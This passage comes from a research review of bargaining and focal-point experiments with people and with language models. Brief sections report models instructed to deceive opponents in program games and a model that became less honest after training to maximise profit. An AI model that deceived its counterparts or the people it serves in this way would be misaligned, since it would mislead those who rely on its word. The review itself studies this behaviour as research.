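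Navarro and Veszteg's taxes did not have this effect, perhaps because equal earnings were still possible and the taxes did not change whether an equal split looked like a compromise. Nydegger and Owen's test was even easier for equal division to pass, because equal division was also efficient. They told ten pairs dividing a dollar that one player could get at most 60 cents, and all ten still chose 50 cents each.

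In the chat logs, players with two mirror-image contracts, such as (40, 120) and (120, 40), agreed in a quarter of games to let rock-paper-scissors decide who got the larger amount. Nothing bound the loser, but the pair almost always kept to the result. With only one unequal contract, players made such an agreement in 2% of games.

The games with one unequal contract have the same structure as the concert game, where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a coin toss. The closest match is the choice between (50, 50) and (40, 70), because the favoured player gains twice as much from the unequal contract as the other loses, as in the concert game. There, 61% of pairs chose the equal contract and 36% chose the unequal one. People readily used a lottery to choose between two outcomes that treated them symmetrically, but hardly ever to choose between an equal split and a larger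 total.

### When one side can commit

The subjects in most of these experiments had equal bargaining power. In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) gave one player the power to commit and supplied two competing standards of fairness. Their 86 pairs played department heads dividing a salary budget. In earlier years the company had given 75% to the better performer and 25% to the other. A general knowledge quiz determined the better performer, and the players then bargained over the new budget. Each could argue for the old 75–25 division or for an equal one.

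In the first version, both players could chat and make offers for ten minutes. In the second, the high performer could also end the talks at any point with a final offer that the other had to accept or reject. In the third, the high performer made one final offer, without chat.

| | Free bargaining | Option of a final offer | Final offer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High performer's average share, when the pair agreed | 55% | 60% | 64% |
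| Fair share for the high performer, according to high performers | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| Fair share for the high performer, according to low performers | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| Failures to agree | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 28 |

The fairness estimates were the players' guesses, made before bargaining, about what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The power to commit hardly affected these estimates, but it did affect the agreements. Only three of the 29 high performers who could make a final offer did so, and the power to commit worked mostly through the low performers' replies. When the high performer made the first offer, the low performer's counteroffer gave the high performer 54% on average, compared with 45% in free bargaining. The further rise in the third version is harder to interpret, because the low performers could no longer argue back.

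Bolton and Karagözoğlu explain the pattern with a modified Nash solution. The two standards limit what each side will accept, and the option of a final offer improves the high performer's fallback, so the high performer's share rises but stays between 50% and 75%. The precedent of a company using a 75–25 division probably also made people more willing to accept unequal offers. People rejected 7% of final offers in Bolton and Karagözoğlu's experiment. In an earlier experiment by List and Cherry, where a quiz also determined the stakes but there was no such precedent, people rejected between 31% and 44% of offers that gave the proposer more than half.

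In standard theory, a player who can make a final offer gets almost everything, because the other player does better with a small share than with nothing. The high performers asked for only 65% on average. They may have feared a refusal or thought that asking for more would be unfair, but programs need not show the same restraint. A developer could protect a program against an unrestrained opponent by having it refuse offers below some threshold, but would have to choose that threshold. The two sides in this experiment disagreed about what was fair. The high performers thought their own fair share was about 66%, while the low performers thought the high performers should get about 57%.

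## Do focal cues still coordinate people when payoffs are unequal?

Two people may agree on an equal split because they like equality or because each expects the other to choose it. To isolate the second motive, experimenters use labels that don't affect anyone's payoff, such as letters or colours. Isoni and colleagues point out that people may value equality or efficiency for its own sake but are much less likely to prefer one letter to another. If players converge on a label, they are probably using it to coordinate.

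Most of these experiments use a symmetric variant of the concert game, in which matching on one option pays (5, 6), for example, and matching on the other pays (6, 5). The players can't communicate or share a coin toss, but they could use a prominent label to coordinate instead. Schelling's reasoning about the two armies implies that each player should follow the label even when it gives them the smaller share.

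### A difference of ten cents

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this idea with two options, X and Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76% of people chose X. The expected coordination rate, which is the chance that two randomly picked players choose the same option, was therefore 0.76² + 0.24², or 64%. In the other versions, X paid player 2 more and Y paid player 1 more. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) reports the choices by role.

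| X pays (player 1, player 2) | Y pays (player 1, player 2) | Player 1s who chose X | Player 2s who chose X | Expected coordination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Players with unequal payoffs matched slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin, which would have produced a match half the time. A difference of ten cents was enough to cause this. Unexpectedly, most players at that difference chose the option that favoured the other person, with 78% of the players disadvantaged by option X choosing it, compared with only 28% of those it favoured. When the difference was $1 or $5, most players chose the option that favoured themselves.

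A famous label did not reliably coordinate people with unequal payoffs either. In unpaid pilot games, people imagined going to either the Sears Tower in Chicago or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When a match at either building paid both players $100, 90% chose the tower. When each building paid a different player an extra dollar, about 60% chose it, and with an extra $10 about half did.

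### Level-k reasoning and team reasoning

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich explain these choices with level-k theory, in which people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-0 players ignore the other player's choice and lean towards whichever option pays them more. They use the label only when the payoffs are equal. Level-1 players choose the best reply to a level-0 player, level-2 players to a level-1 player, and so on.

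Suppose level-0 players choose the option that pays them more 52% of the time. A level-1 player 1 then expects player 2 to choose X with probability 0.52. In the ten-cent game, X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 on average to player 1, and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so player 1 chooses X. In the $6 game, Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so player 1 chooses Y. The same reversal appears in the table.

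Level-2 players do the opposite of level-1 players because they expect to be paired with one. A pair therefore matches only if one player is at level 1 and the other at level 2. If 70% of players are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, this happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, however large the payoff difference. The observed matching rates were between 38% and 47%.

The rival theory is team reasoning, in which each player asks which rule would be best for both if both followed it, rather than looking for a best reply. In the ten-cent game, "choose X" would give one player $5 and the other $5.10, while choosing at random would give each only about $2.50 on average. Players who reasoned as a team would therefore choose X in both roles, which is not what happened.

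Level-k theory also fails to predict some choices. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) cites two games from an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden. In the first, the three options paid (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), and 69% of players chose the third. Level-k theory implies that nobody above level 0 would choose it, whereas team reasoning recommends it because it is the only option that stands out. In the second game, the third option paid (9, 8), and only 5.6% chose it, even though it still stood out and two players who both chose it would have earned far more than they could expect from guessing between the other two.

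Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains coordination. In their games, people were more likely to reason as a team when the best outcome for the team was also the most equal, and less likely to do so when every other option was better for the players.

### Higher stakes and more obvious labels

In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether people pay more attention to a useful label when they have more to lose. In the experiment, 288 students in Norwich each chose a slip of paper marked A or B. Each row of the table covers 96 students, half with equal payoffs and half with unequal ones.

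| Payoffs for matching | Expected coordination rate, equal payoffs | Expected coordination rate, unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each, or £0.50 and £0.60 | 75% | 50% |
| £5 each, or £5 and £6 | 72% | 50% |
| £15 each, or £15 and £18 | 96% | 50% |

Higher stakes made the label more useful for coordinating only when the payoffs were equal. With unequal payoffs, players in neither role chose A significantly more or less than half the time, even though failing to match could cost a player £15 and matching on their preferred option instead of the other was worth only £3 more. Neither theory explains why the highest stakes improved coordination in the equal game.

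Making the label more obvious has worked better. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, showed players a pie with one red slice and between one and ten white ones. Both players had to choose the same slice. People chose the red slice about 20% more often when it stood out among ten white slices than when it was beside only one. This was true with both equal payoffs and mirror-image payoffs such as (15, 6) and (6, 15), although conflict still reduced the number of people who chose red.

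The extra slices made no difference in most games whose options also differed in total payoff or inequality, such as (20, 10) against (10, 11). The four-division example is such a game, because its corners are not mirror images. Players there would have several features of the payoffs to choose by besides a label.

Competing cues can hinder coordination even when nobody's interests conflict. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) reports an experiment in which pairs of students could earn $5 each by choosing the same name from a list of three. When the list was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the only city. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced Buchanan and Pierce, only 22% chose Tianjin, and the rest divided almost evenly between the presidents. Yet 80% of another group picked out Tianjin from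 the second list when asked to find the item that was different. People could see the cue that would have helped them coordinate, but the famous names drew them away from it. Two agents that both know several prominent bargaining solutions might have the same difficulty.

### Dividing objects on a table

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni et al., 2013) uses a game that resembles bargaining more than choosing between X and Y does. Two players have bases on opposite sides of a grid, with discs worth various amounts of money between them. Without communicating, each player chooses which discs to claim. Each gets the value of the discs they claimed, unless their claims overlap, in which case both get nothing.

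The cue is distance, since each player can claim the discs nearer to their own base. For comparison, some versions place every disc equally far from both bases. The table shows the players' expected earnings as a share of the money available.

| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer to each player | Both discs equally near |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
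| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

Distance helped significantly in every case except the last. In the £6 and £5 game, about three-quarters of players on each side claimed the nearer disc, which means that many accepted £5 and let the other player have £6. These results support Schelling much more than those of the X and Y games. One reason may be that a nearby object seems to belong to the player beside it, whereas the letter X has no connection with either player.

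*Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) defends distance as a fair test, even though its association with ownership brings in ideas about who deserves what. The paper argues that Schelling thought focal points worked through exactly such analogies, and that distance gives the players no information about their payoffs. This seems right as a defence of Schelling, but it also means that agents without the same associations might not respond to the same cue.

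Conflict over which option to choose reduced coordination more than unequal payoffs did in *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020). The two usually occur together, but the paper separates them with a story about a couple who must meet at one of two pizza restaurants. The wife will enjoy the evening more than the husband at either restaurant, but neither minds which one they choose. Even when one player stood to get 17 and the other 4, players coordinated more often in this game than when each had a different favourite.

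Transparent agents have little reason to think that concealing their payoffs would make a shared cue more effective. In the 2017 paper, Isoni and colleagues gave each disc a separate value for each player, and sometimes told players only their own values. Those players didn't know whether their interests conflicted, and their private information couldn't help them coordinate. But they still paid attention to it, and claimed the nearer disc significantly less often than players who knew they were in conflict. Players who didn't know which disc was worth more to anyone did better, but still not as well as players whose discs were all worth the same.

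*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) tests the two theories of reasoning more directly, using a newer version of the game. Players keep every disc that only they claim and lose only the discs that both claim. Claiming everything can therefore never earn a player less than claiming some of the discs, so level-k theory predicts that people will claim everything. But if both do, both get nothing. Among 100 participants, the share who claimed everything ranged from 35% to 63% across 24 games. Most of the others claimed one player's share of the most equal division that used all the discs, and they claimed near discs more often than far ones. This fits team reasoning, though some people may have thought it greedy to claim everything. Players whom the layout favoured sometimes declined the advantage, as most had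 in the ten-cent game.

### Cues that single out a player

Some cues point to a person instead of an option. Isoni and colleagues' 2020 review describes an experiment by Russell Cooper and co-authors (1993) in which a match paid one player 600 points and the other 200. The table shows how often pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome.

| What was special about the first player | Pairs who reached the first player's favourite |
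|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Could take 100 points for each player instead of playing | 63% |
| Chose first, but the second player couldn't see the choice | 62% |
| Could send a message that bound nobody | 96% |

Turning down an option worth 300 points could have acted as a signal, since a player who does so presumably hopes for 600. But turning down 100 points doesn't reveal which outcome the player hopes for, because either way of matching pays more. The option seems to have worked by drawing attention to the player who had it. Choosing first had almost the same effect, although it gave that player no additional power.

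The review also covers a card game by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1992). Two players held four aces between them, which were worth £10 together and nothing separately. Each demanded a share, and they got their demands if the total was no more than £10. When each held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one held three and the other held one, splitting the money in proportion to the aces would have given them £7.50 and £2.50. A third of the players with one ace asked for £2.50, but of those with three, only 12% asked for £7.50 and 24% asked for £6. About half the players in each position still asked for £5.

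These mixed responses lost the players money, and a cue that only one side follows can be as wasteful as no cue. If we pair the players at random, in about 17% of pairs the one with three aces asks for £6 or £7.50 while the other asks for £5, and both get nothing. In another 17%, the demands are £5 and £2.50, which leaves a quarter of the money unclaimed.

Cues can also rely on prejudice. In Håkan Holm's experiments in Sweden, both men and women were more likely to insist on the outcome they preferred when they knew the other player was a woman. This helped mixed pairs coordinate, at the women's expense, but made coordination harder for pairs of women.

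### Talking before a deadline

People usually talk when they bargain, and Schelling argued that cues would matter even then. If the talks end at a fixed time, the players must make their final claims without another chance to respond, as in the silent games. If both know that a cue would settle that final round, neither will accept less beforehand than the cue would give them, so the cue should shape the whole negotiation.

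In a 2014 experiment, Isoni and colleagues gave pairs of players 90 seconds to claim discs, see each other's claims and change their own. When the discs were worth £6 and £5, with one nearer to each player, 97% of the 72 pairs agreed. The player nearer the £6 disc got it in 58% of pairs, and the other player got it in 39%. When both discs were equally near to the two players, 96% of pairs still agreed, so distance affected who got more, but players rarely needed it to agree.

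The effect of distance disappeared when more depended on who got which disc. With discs worth £8 and £3, the player nearer the £8 disc got it in 39% of pairs and the other player got it in 35%. About a quarter of pairs failed to agree. Players also favoured an equal split over the one distance suggested when the discs allowed it. In one game with six discs, the layout suggested £6 for one player and £4 for the other, but 79% of pairs divided the discs so that each player got £5, and only 12.5% followed the layout.

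Every pair had the same deadline, so the experiment can't separate the deadline's effect from that of communication. But the final seconds gave players a reason to concede, because either player could still rescue the deal by withdrawing a claim. Two authors who submit programs without consulting each other can't do this. Even if their programs can read each other perfectly, they are in the position of the silent players unless they write the programs to revise their demands after a clash.

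## What do current AI systems do when they have to divide a surplus?

A language model may itself write a bargaining program. Such models learn from human-written text, so they could have picked up the cues that help people coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list, such as Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Depending on the instructions, participants pick any option they like, guess what a partner picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner.

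### Matching without communication

The coordination score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice would score about 1, and the highest possible score with five options is 5. The table gives average scores for people, three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all answering without hints about how to choose.

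| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama (70B) | Qwen (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched much more often when they were trying to. The models' scores changed far less, so much of their success seems to come from similar habits rather than from looking for an answer that a partner would also find obvious. Aharon and colleagues found that people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions than models pooled from different families. They write that people also did better on these questions than models from a single family, although Llama's average above is slightly higher than the human average.

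Models sometimes fail to coordinate in surprising ways. When asked to choose the same item as a partner from champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy, people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime, which few people would notice.

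Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not help. Scores sometimes fell as effort rose. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. A prompt about local culture worked better. Models told that they and their partner came from Nottingham matched each other at least as often as people did.

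Without such a prompt, mixing people with the larger GPT-oss model lowered the coordination score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone. Aharon and colleagues also asked three newer closed models, GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, but did not include these models in the bargaining game described next.

### Dividing discs when clashes are costly

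The questions above involve no conflict, since both players want the same match. The Bargaining Table, a game that Aharon and colleagues took from an earlier experiment, adds conflict. Two players have squares on a nine-by-nine board with numbered discs scattered around it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

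Any assignment of the discs is an equilibrium if both players choose it, and all of these assignments divide the same total. The players therefore have many efficient divisions to choose from and only the board's layout to guide them. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss play against recorded choices by university students. The table shows total points over ten boards, whose discs are worth 104 points in all.

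| How the first player chooses | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Claims every disc, as does the second player | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

In every row but the last, the second player's choices come from students. GPT-oss played much like the rule that gives each disc to the nearer player, and both sides did better than when students played each other. These models also seem to use distance, which helped people in Isoni and colleagues' experiments.

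The fourth row is less reassuring because the students conceded discs worth almost half the total, so a player who claimed everything earned more than GPT-oss did and left the other player with a loss. GPT-oss did not exploit this even when told to maximise its own payoff. The larger model averaged 27.3 points with that instruction and 28.5 without it. A program that claimed everything might do better against people, but two such programs playing each other would each lose 20.8 points.

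Model size mattered more than reasoning effort. Without special instructions, the smaller and larger GPT-oss models each earned about 28.5 points, but the student partner earned 18.8 points when paired with the smaller model and 32.0 when paired with the larger. The larger model contested fewer discs, and almost all the benefit went to its partner.

### Can common training data serve as a focal point?

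Two agents that run on the same model share its habits without agreeing on anything, and partly transparent agents may know only that they have a common origin. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family matched each other substantially more often than models from a mix of families, because their answers varied less. If a few models come to do most of the world's automated bargaining, their shared habits could determine many divisions that theory leaves open.

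But as with superrationality, copies that give the same answer may still fail to agree in an asymmetric game, where their demands have to be compatible. If a model tends to ask for whichever division favours its own role, two copies in different roles will make conflicting demands because they share that tendency.

Some of the habits in these experiments also depend on how the options are presented. A model that chooses the first item on a list matches its copy only if both see the list in the same order. Models from other families may not share these habits. Aharon and colleagues point out that if the two players find different equilibria most prominent, the game has no common focal point. Training text probably makes a common focal point harder to find, because it describes several bargaining solutions, each with its own supporters.

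Owners can also change a model's behavior with a prompt or further training, and they have a reason to if the usual division gives them the smaller share. A common origin therefore helps most when each agent can check that the other still behaves like the original model.

### Programs that models write and read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can understand a strategy from its code. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop models from relying on familiar names such as "tit for tat", they repeated the test without comments and class names, and again with every name scrambled.

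| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The last three models reasoned step by step before answering. Models were less accurate at predicting programs that use random numbers. Even at the best of these scores, a model mispredicts about one program in eight. In a program game, such an error could lead a program to punish an opponent that was willing to accept its terms. A bargaining program may be harder to read than these, because the reader needs to know every division it would accept, not just whether it cooperates.

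In the second part of the study, a single model, Kimi-K2, wrote programs that received each other's code as input. Over ten rounds of rewriting, it could also inspect its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where this would help.

The honest agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics and sometimes copied their opponents' code. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones to use feints often, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result. Programs analysed each other's code most in the first round. Later programs relied more on the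 history of play, although the model still adapted them to what the opponent had done.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which goals would spread if the more successful agents multiplied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over.

Both games have an obvious cooperative target. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is mutual cooperation. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid of red and blue coins. Each gets a point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points if the opponent collects one. The players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. The experiment shows that models can write programs that respond to other programs, but it doesn't test how they would choose among efficient divisions that the players rank differently.

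*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a more systematic procedure, in which the model repeatedly rewrites its program as a best reply to the opponent's current code, guided by the resulting payoffs and automated tests. The paper reports success on several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. In the four-division example, the result of a best-reply procedure would depend heavily on the players' first programs. If one player's first program made an extreme demand, the other's best reply would be to give way, as in a commitment race.

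### Strategies in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), strategies are short documents in English rather than code. One player, the dictator, can split a sum equally with the other or keep it all, and the dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the other player's. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass used Claude Opus 4.6 for the main tournament and repeated the judgements with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. These models are much newer than the ones in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test of transparency.

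Writing strategies in plain language avoids some problems of writing them in code. A model can recognise a cooperative strategy in unfamiliar wording, whereas Tennenholtz's program accepts only an exact copy of itself. One strategy, Mirror, shares only with those who would share with it. When Mirror meets its own copy, "both share" and "both take" are equally consistent with the text. Claude Opus 4.6 settled on sharing, without the formal logic that FairBot needs.

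Two of the nine strategies in the tournament failed to cooperate with each other for a different reason. Cooperation Coalition refuses to share with anyone it considers too generous, because unconditional generosity rewards exploiters. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Each shares with its own copies, but Cooperation Coalition takes from Chivalry because it judges Chivalry too generous, and Chivalry takes from Cooperation Coalition because Cooperation Coalition would take from someone who always shares. They take from each other even though both were written to support cooperation and could read each other's full text. Their conflict closely resembles the one between Kokotajlo's two systems, except that they disagree about whom to reward and not about how much each should get, since an equal split is the only agreement available.

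### Which compromise looks best?

In some studies, people and models judge a division as outsiders. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, described a health department's proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and asked which was the best compromise. In one example, the proposals would reduce the cost of a medical visit by the amounts below.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
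|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest utilitarian sum, and the third has the highest Nash product. In scenarios where the two rules led to different choices, people who saw charts illustrating both rules chose the Nash option 73% of the time and the utilitarian option 11% of the time. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. People without charts seem to have found the task difficult, since they chose the best proposal only 42% of the time even when it was best under both rules.

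This set of scenarios can't show that people favour the product itself. Every group gets 1, 51 or 101, so the two rules rank a pair of proposals in opposite orders only when one gives every group 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. Someone who simply liked equal outcomes would appear to support the Nash product. Moore and colleagues found better evidence in scenarios with randomly drawn outcomes, where people showed the same preference, and in comparisons where people also favoured the Nash option over rules that penalise inequality or maximise the smallest gain. All the respondents were in the United States, and none had anything at stake.

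The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the Nash option even more often than people did. But when the same proposal was best under both rules, GPT-4 picked it no more often than chance in three of the four versions of the test that used outcomes of 1, 51 and 101. It did better with randomly drawn outcomes. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing.

These results are dated, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) examines more broadly whether models' judgements about fair distribution match human values. Even a clear answer would not tell us how a model bargains for an owner, since the same model might recommend one division as a judge and demand another as a party.

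### Bargaining over a price

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested newer models in negotiations between a buyer and a seller. Each side had a limit (the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept). In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each model played against itself 80 times under each condition. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

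| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

When both sides knew both limits, every model settled close to an equal split of the surplus. An equal split is the Nash solution, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat it, but the other three solutions also give or allow it, as in the earlier example of splitting $10. The result shows that models that can see each other's limits come close to an obvious focal point. It doesn't show what they would do if the solutions gave different splits.

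In the other columns, the side that knew less did better, contrary to the usual theory that the better-informed side gets most of the surplus. An agent that didn't know the other's limit usually opened with a price beyond it, while the informed agent made a milder opening offer and conceded more. Agents that reveal their limits to each other would remove this advantage, but an agent might prefer to remain ignorant, as in a commitment race.

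Training can make models bargain harder. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, it got better deals but became less honest. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, the seller became aggressive and took the larger share of the surplus. The total gain also fell, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

### What prompts, roles and model strength change

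In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium of the same game, in which the players update their beliefs as offers arrive. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before discounting for delay. But they took about three rounds on average, against 1.25 in the equilibrium, and under the assumed discount rates they lost between 21% and 34% of the surplus to delay.

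When models played against themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. If each side demanded its usual share, a Qwen buyer and an OpenAI seller would together demand 130% of the surplus, 70% for the buyer and 60% for the seller. The models in these experiments could exchange offers and adjust, but the division still shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points when two companies' models swapped roles as buyer and seller.

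Models in the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while those in the strongest tier never did. Within a model family, stronger models also got a larger share of the surplus. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9%, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Stronger models had no such advantage against other families. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% as a seller against models from the other two companies.

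In Liang and Xu's experiments, the prompt had the largest effect on how agents divided the surplus. It told each agent how patient it and its opponent were, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental design explained. In Rubinstein's model, too, the more patient player gets a larger share. But a firm can give its agent any level of patience, regardless of how much delay costs the firm, and a well-chosen setting raises its profit. If the other side reads the prompt, it learns how long the agent will hold out. This makes the agent's threat to wait more credible without revealing what delay actually costs the firm. Liang and Xu also found that allowing only numerical offers raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% in games between copies of GPT-5-mini.

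A larger tournament suggests that agents also have a reason to open with hard demands. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five leading models play each other in 15,000 negotiations in which each side knew only its own limit. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded gradually. It got the largest share and the most deals, while a cautious model that conceded quickly had the lowest share and the fewest deals as a buyer. The successful model's opponents could not see how far it would concede. If they could read its plan, they would have a strong reason to wait for its last offer.

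In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), too, reaching agreement did not guarantee good terms. Among models that agreed at least 97% of the time, scores for surplus obtained ranged from 0.52 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which agreed most often, to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Older models were more accommodating. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a game where three players traded coloured chips. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, but the other players often refused them. GPT-4o offered the other players more, and they usually accepted. We can therefore infer little from similar totals about how each group reached them or how it would treat a tougher opponent.

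An instruction to cooperate can lead models to a particular efficient outcome. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a repeated bidding game whose equilibrium wastes much of the possible gain. Agents told to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish exploitation gradually lowered their bids and settled on the outcome with the largest total payoff. This is the utilitarian solution, but the prompt had already told them to bid low.

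Designers can also specify the rule for dividing a surplus. Kramár and colleagues (2022) built agents for the board game Diplomacy that chose agreements using the Nash bargaining solution. Because the designers chose the rule, these agreements are not evidence of which division an AI system would choose by itself.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have placed transparent agents in an asymmetric game with several efficient divisions. The Bargaining Table offers many divisions, but the players can't read each other's strategies. Glass's tournament lets players read each other's strategies, but the dictator can only share equally or take everything.

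Two studies add another missing element, enforceable contracts. *CoopEval* (2026) has models propose contracts and mediators for four social dilemmas, and checks whether the proposals make cooperation stable. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a game closer to a bargaining problem. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a small board by giving up a chip of the right colour for each square. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each remaining chip is worth 5. On asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

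Suppose Red's shortest route needs only its own chips, and Blue needs one red chip. Without a trade, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If they swap one chip for one, both score 70, so Red gains nothing by helping. If Blue gives eight chips for the one it needs, Red scores 105 and Blue scores 35, so each gains 35. Equal scores and equal gains therefore require very different terms, as they did for Navarro and Veszteg's farmers.

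Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models, each playing against a copy of itself. The models did poorly on asymmetric boards, and they got better results from contracts they negotiated themselves than from ordinary trading. The players could bind themselves to an agreement, but neither could see how the other would bargain.

The four-division example would be a simple way to fill the gap. Two models would each write a program that reads the other's before demanding tickets, and researchers would record which division they reached and how often they got nothing. Counting player II's payoff in half-tickets in some games would test whether the models look for equal numbers, since the change of unit changes which corner has them. The experiment would need pairs of models from different families as well as pairs of copies, because copies might agree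 only because they share a habit.

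## What can agents do when each holds a different division to be fair?

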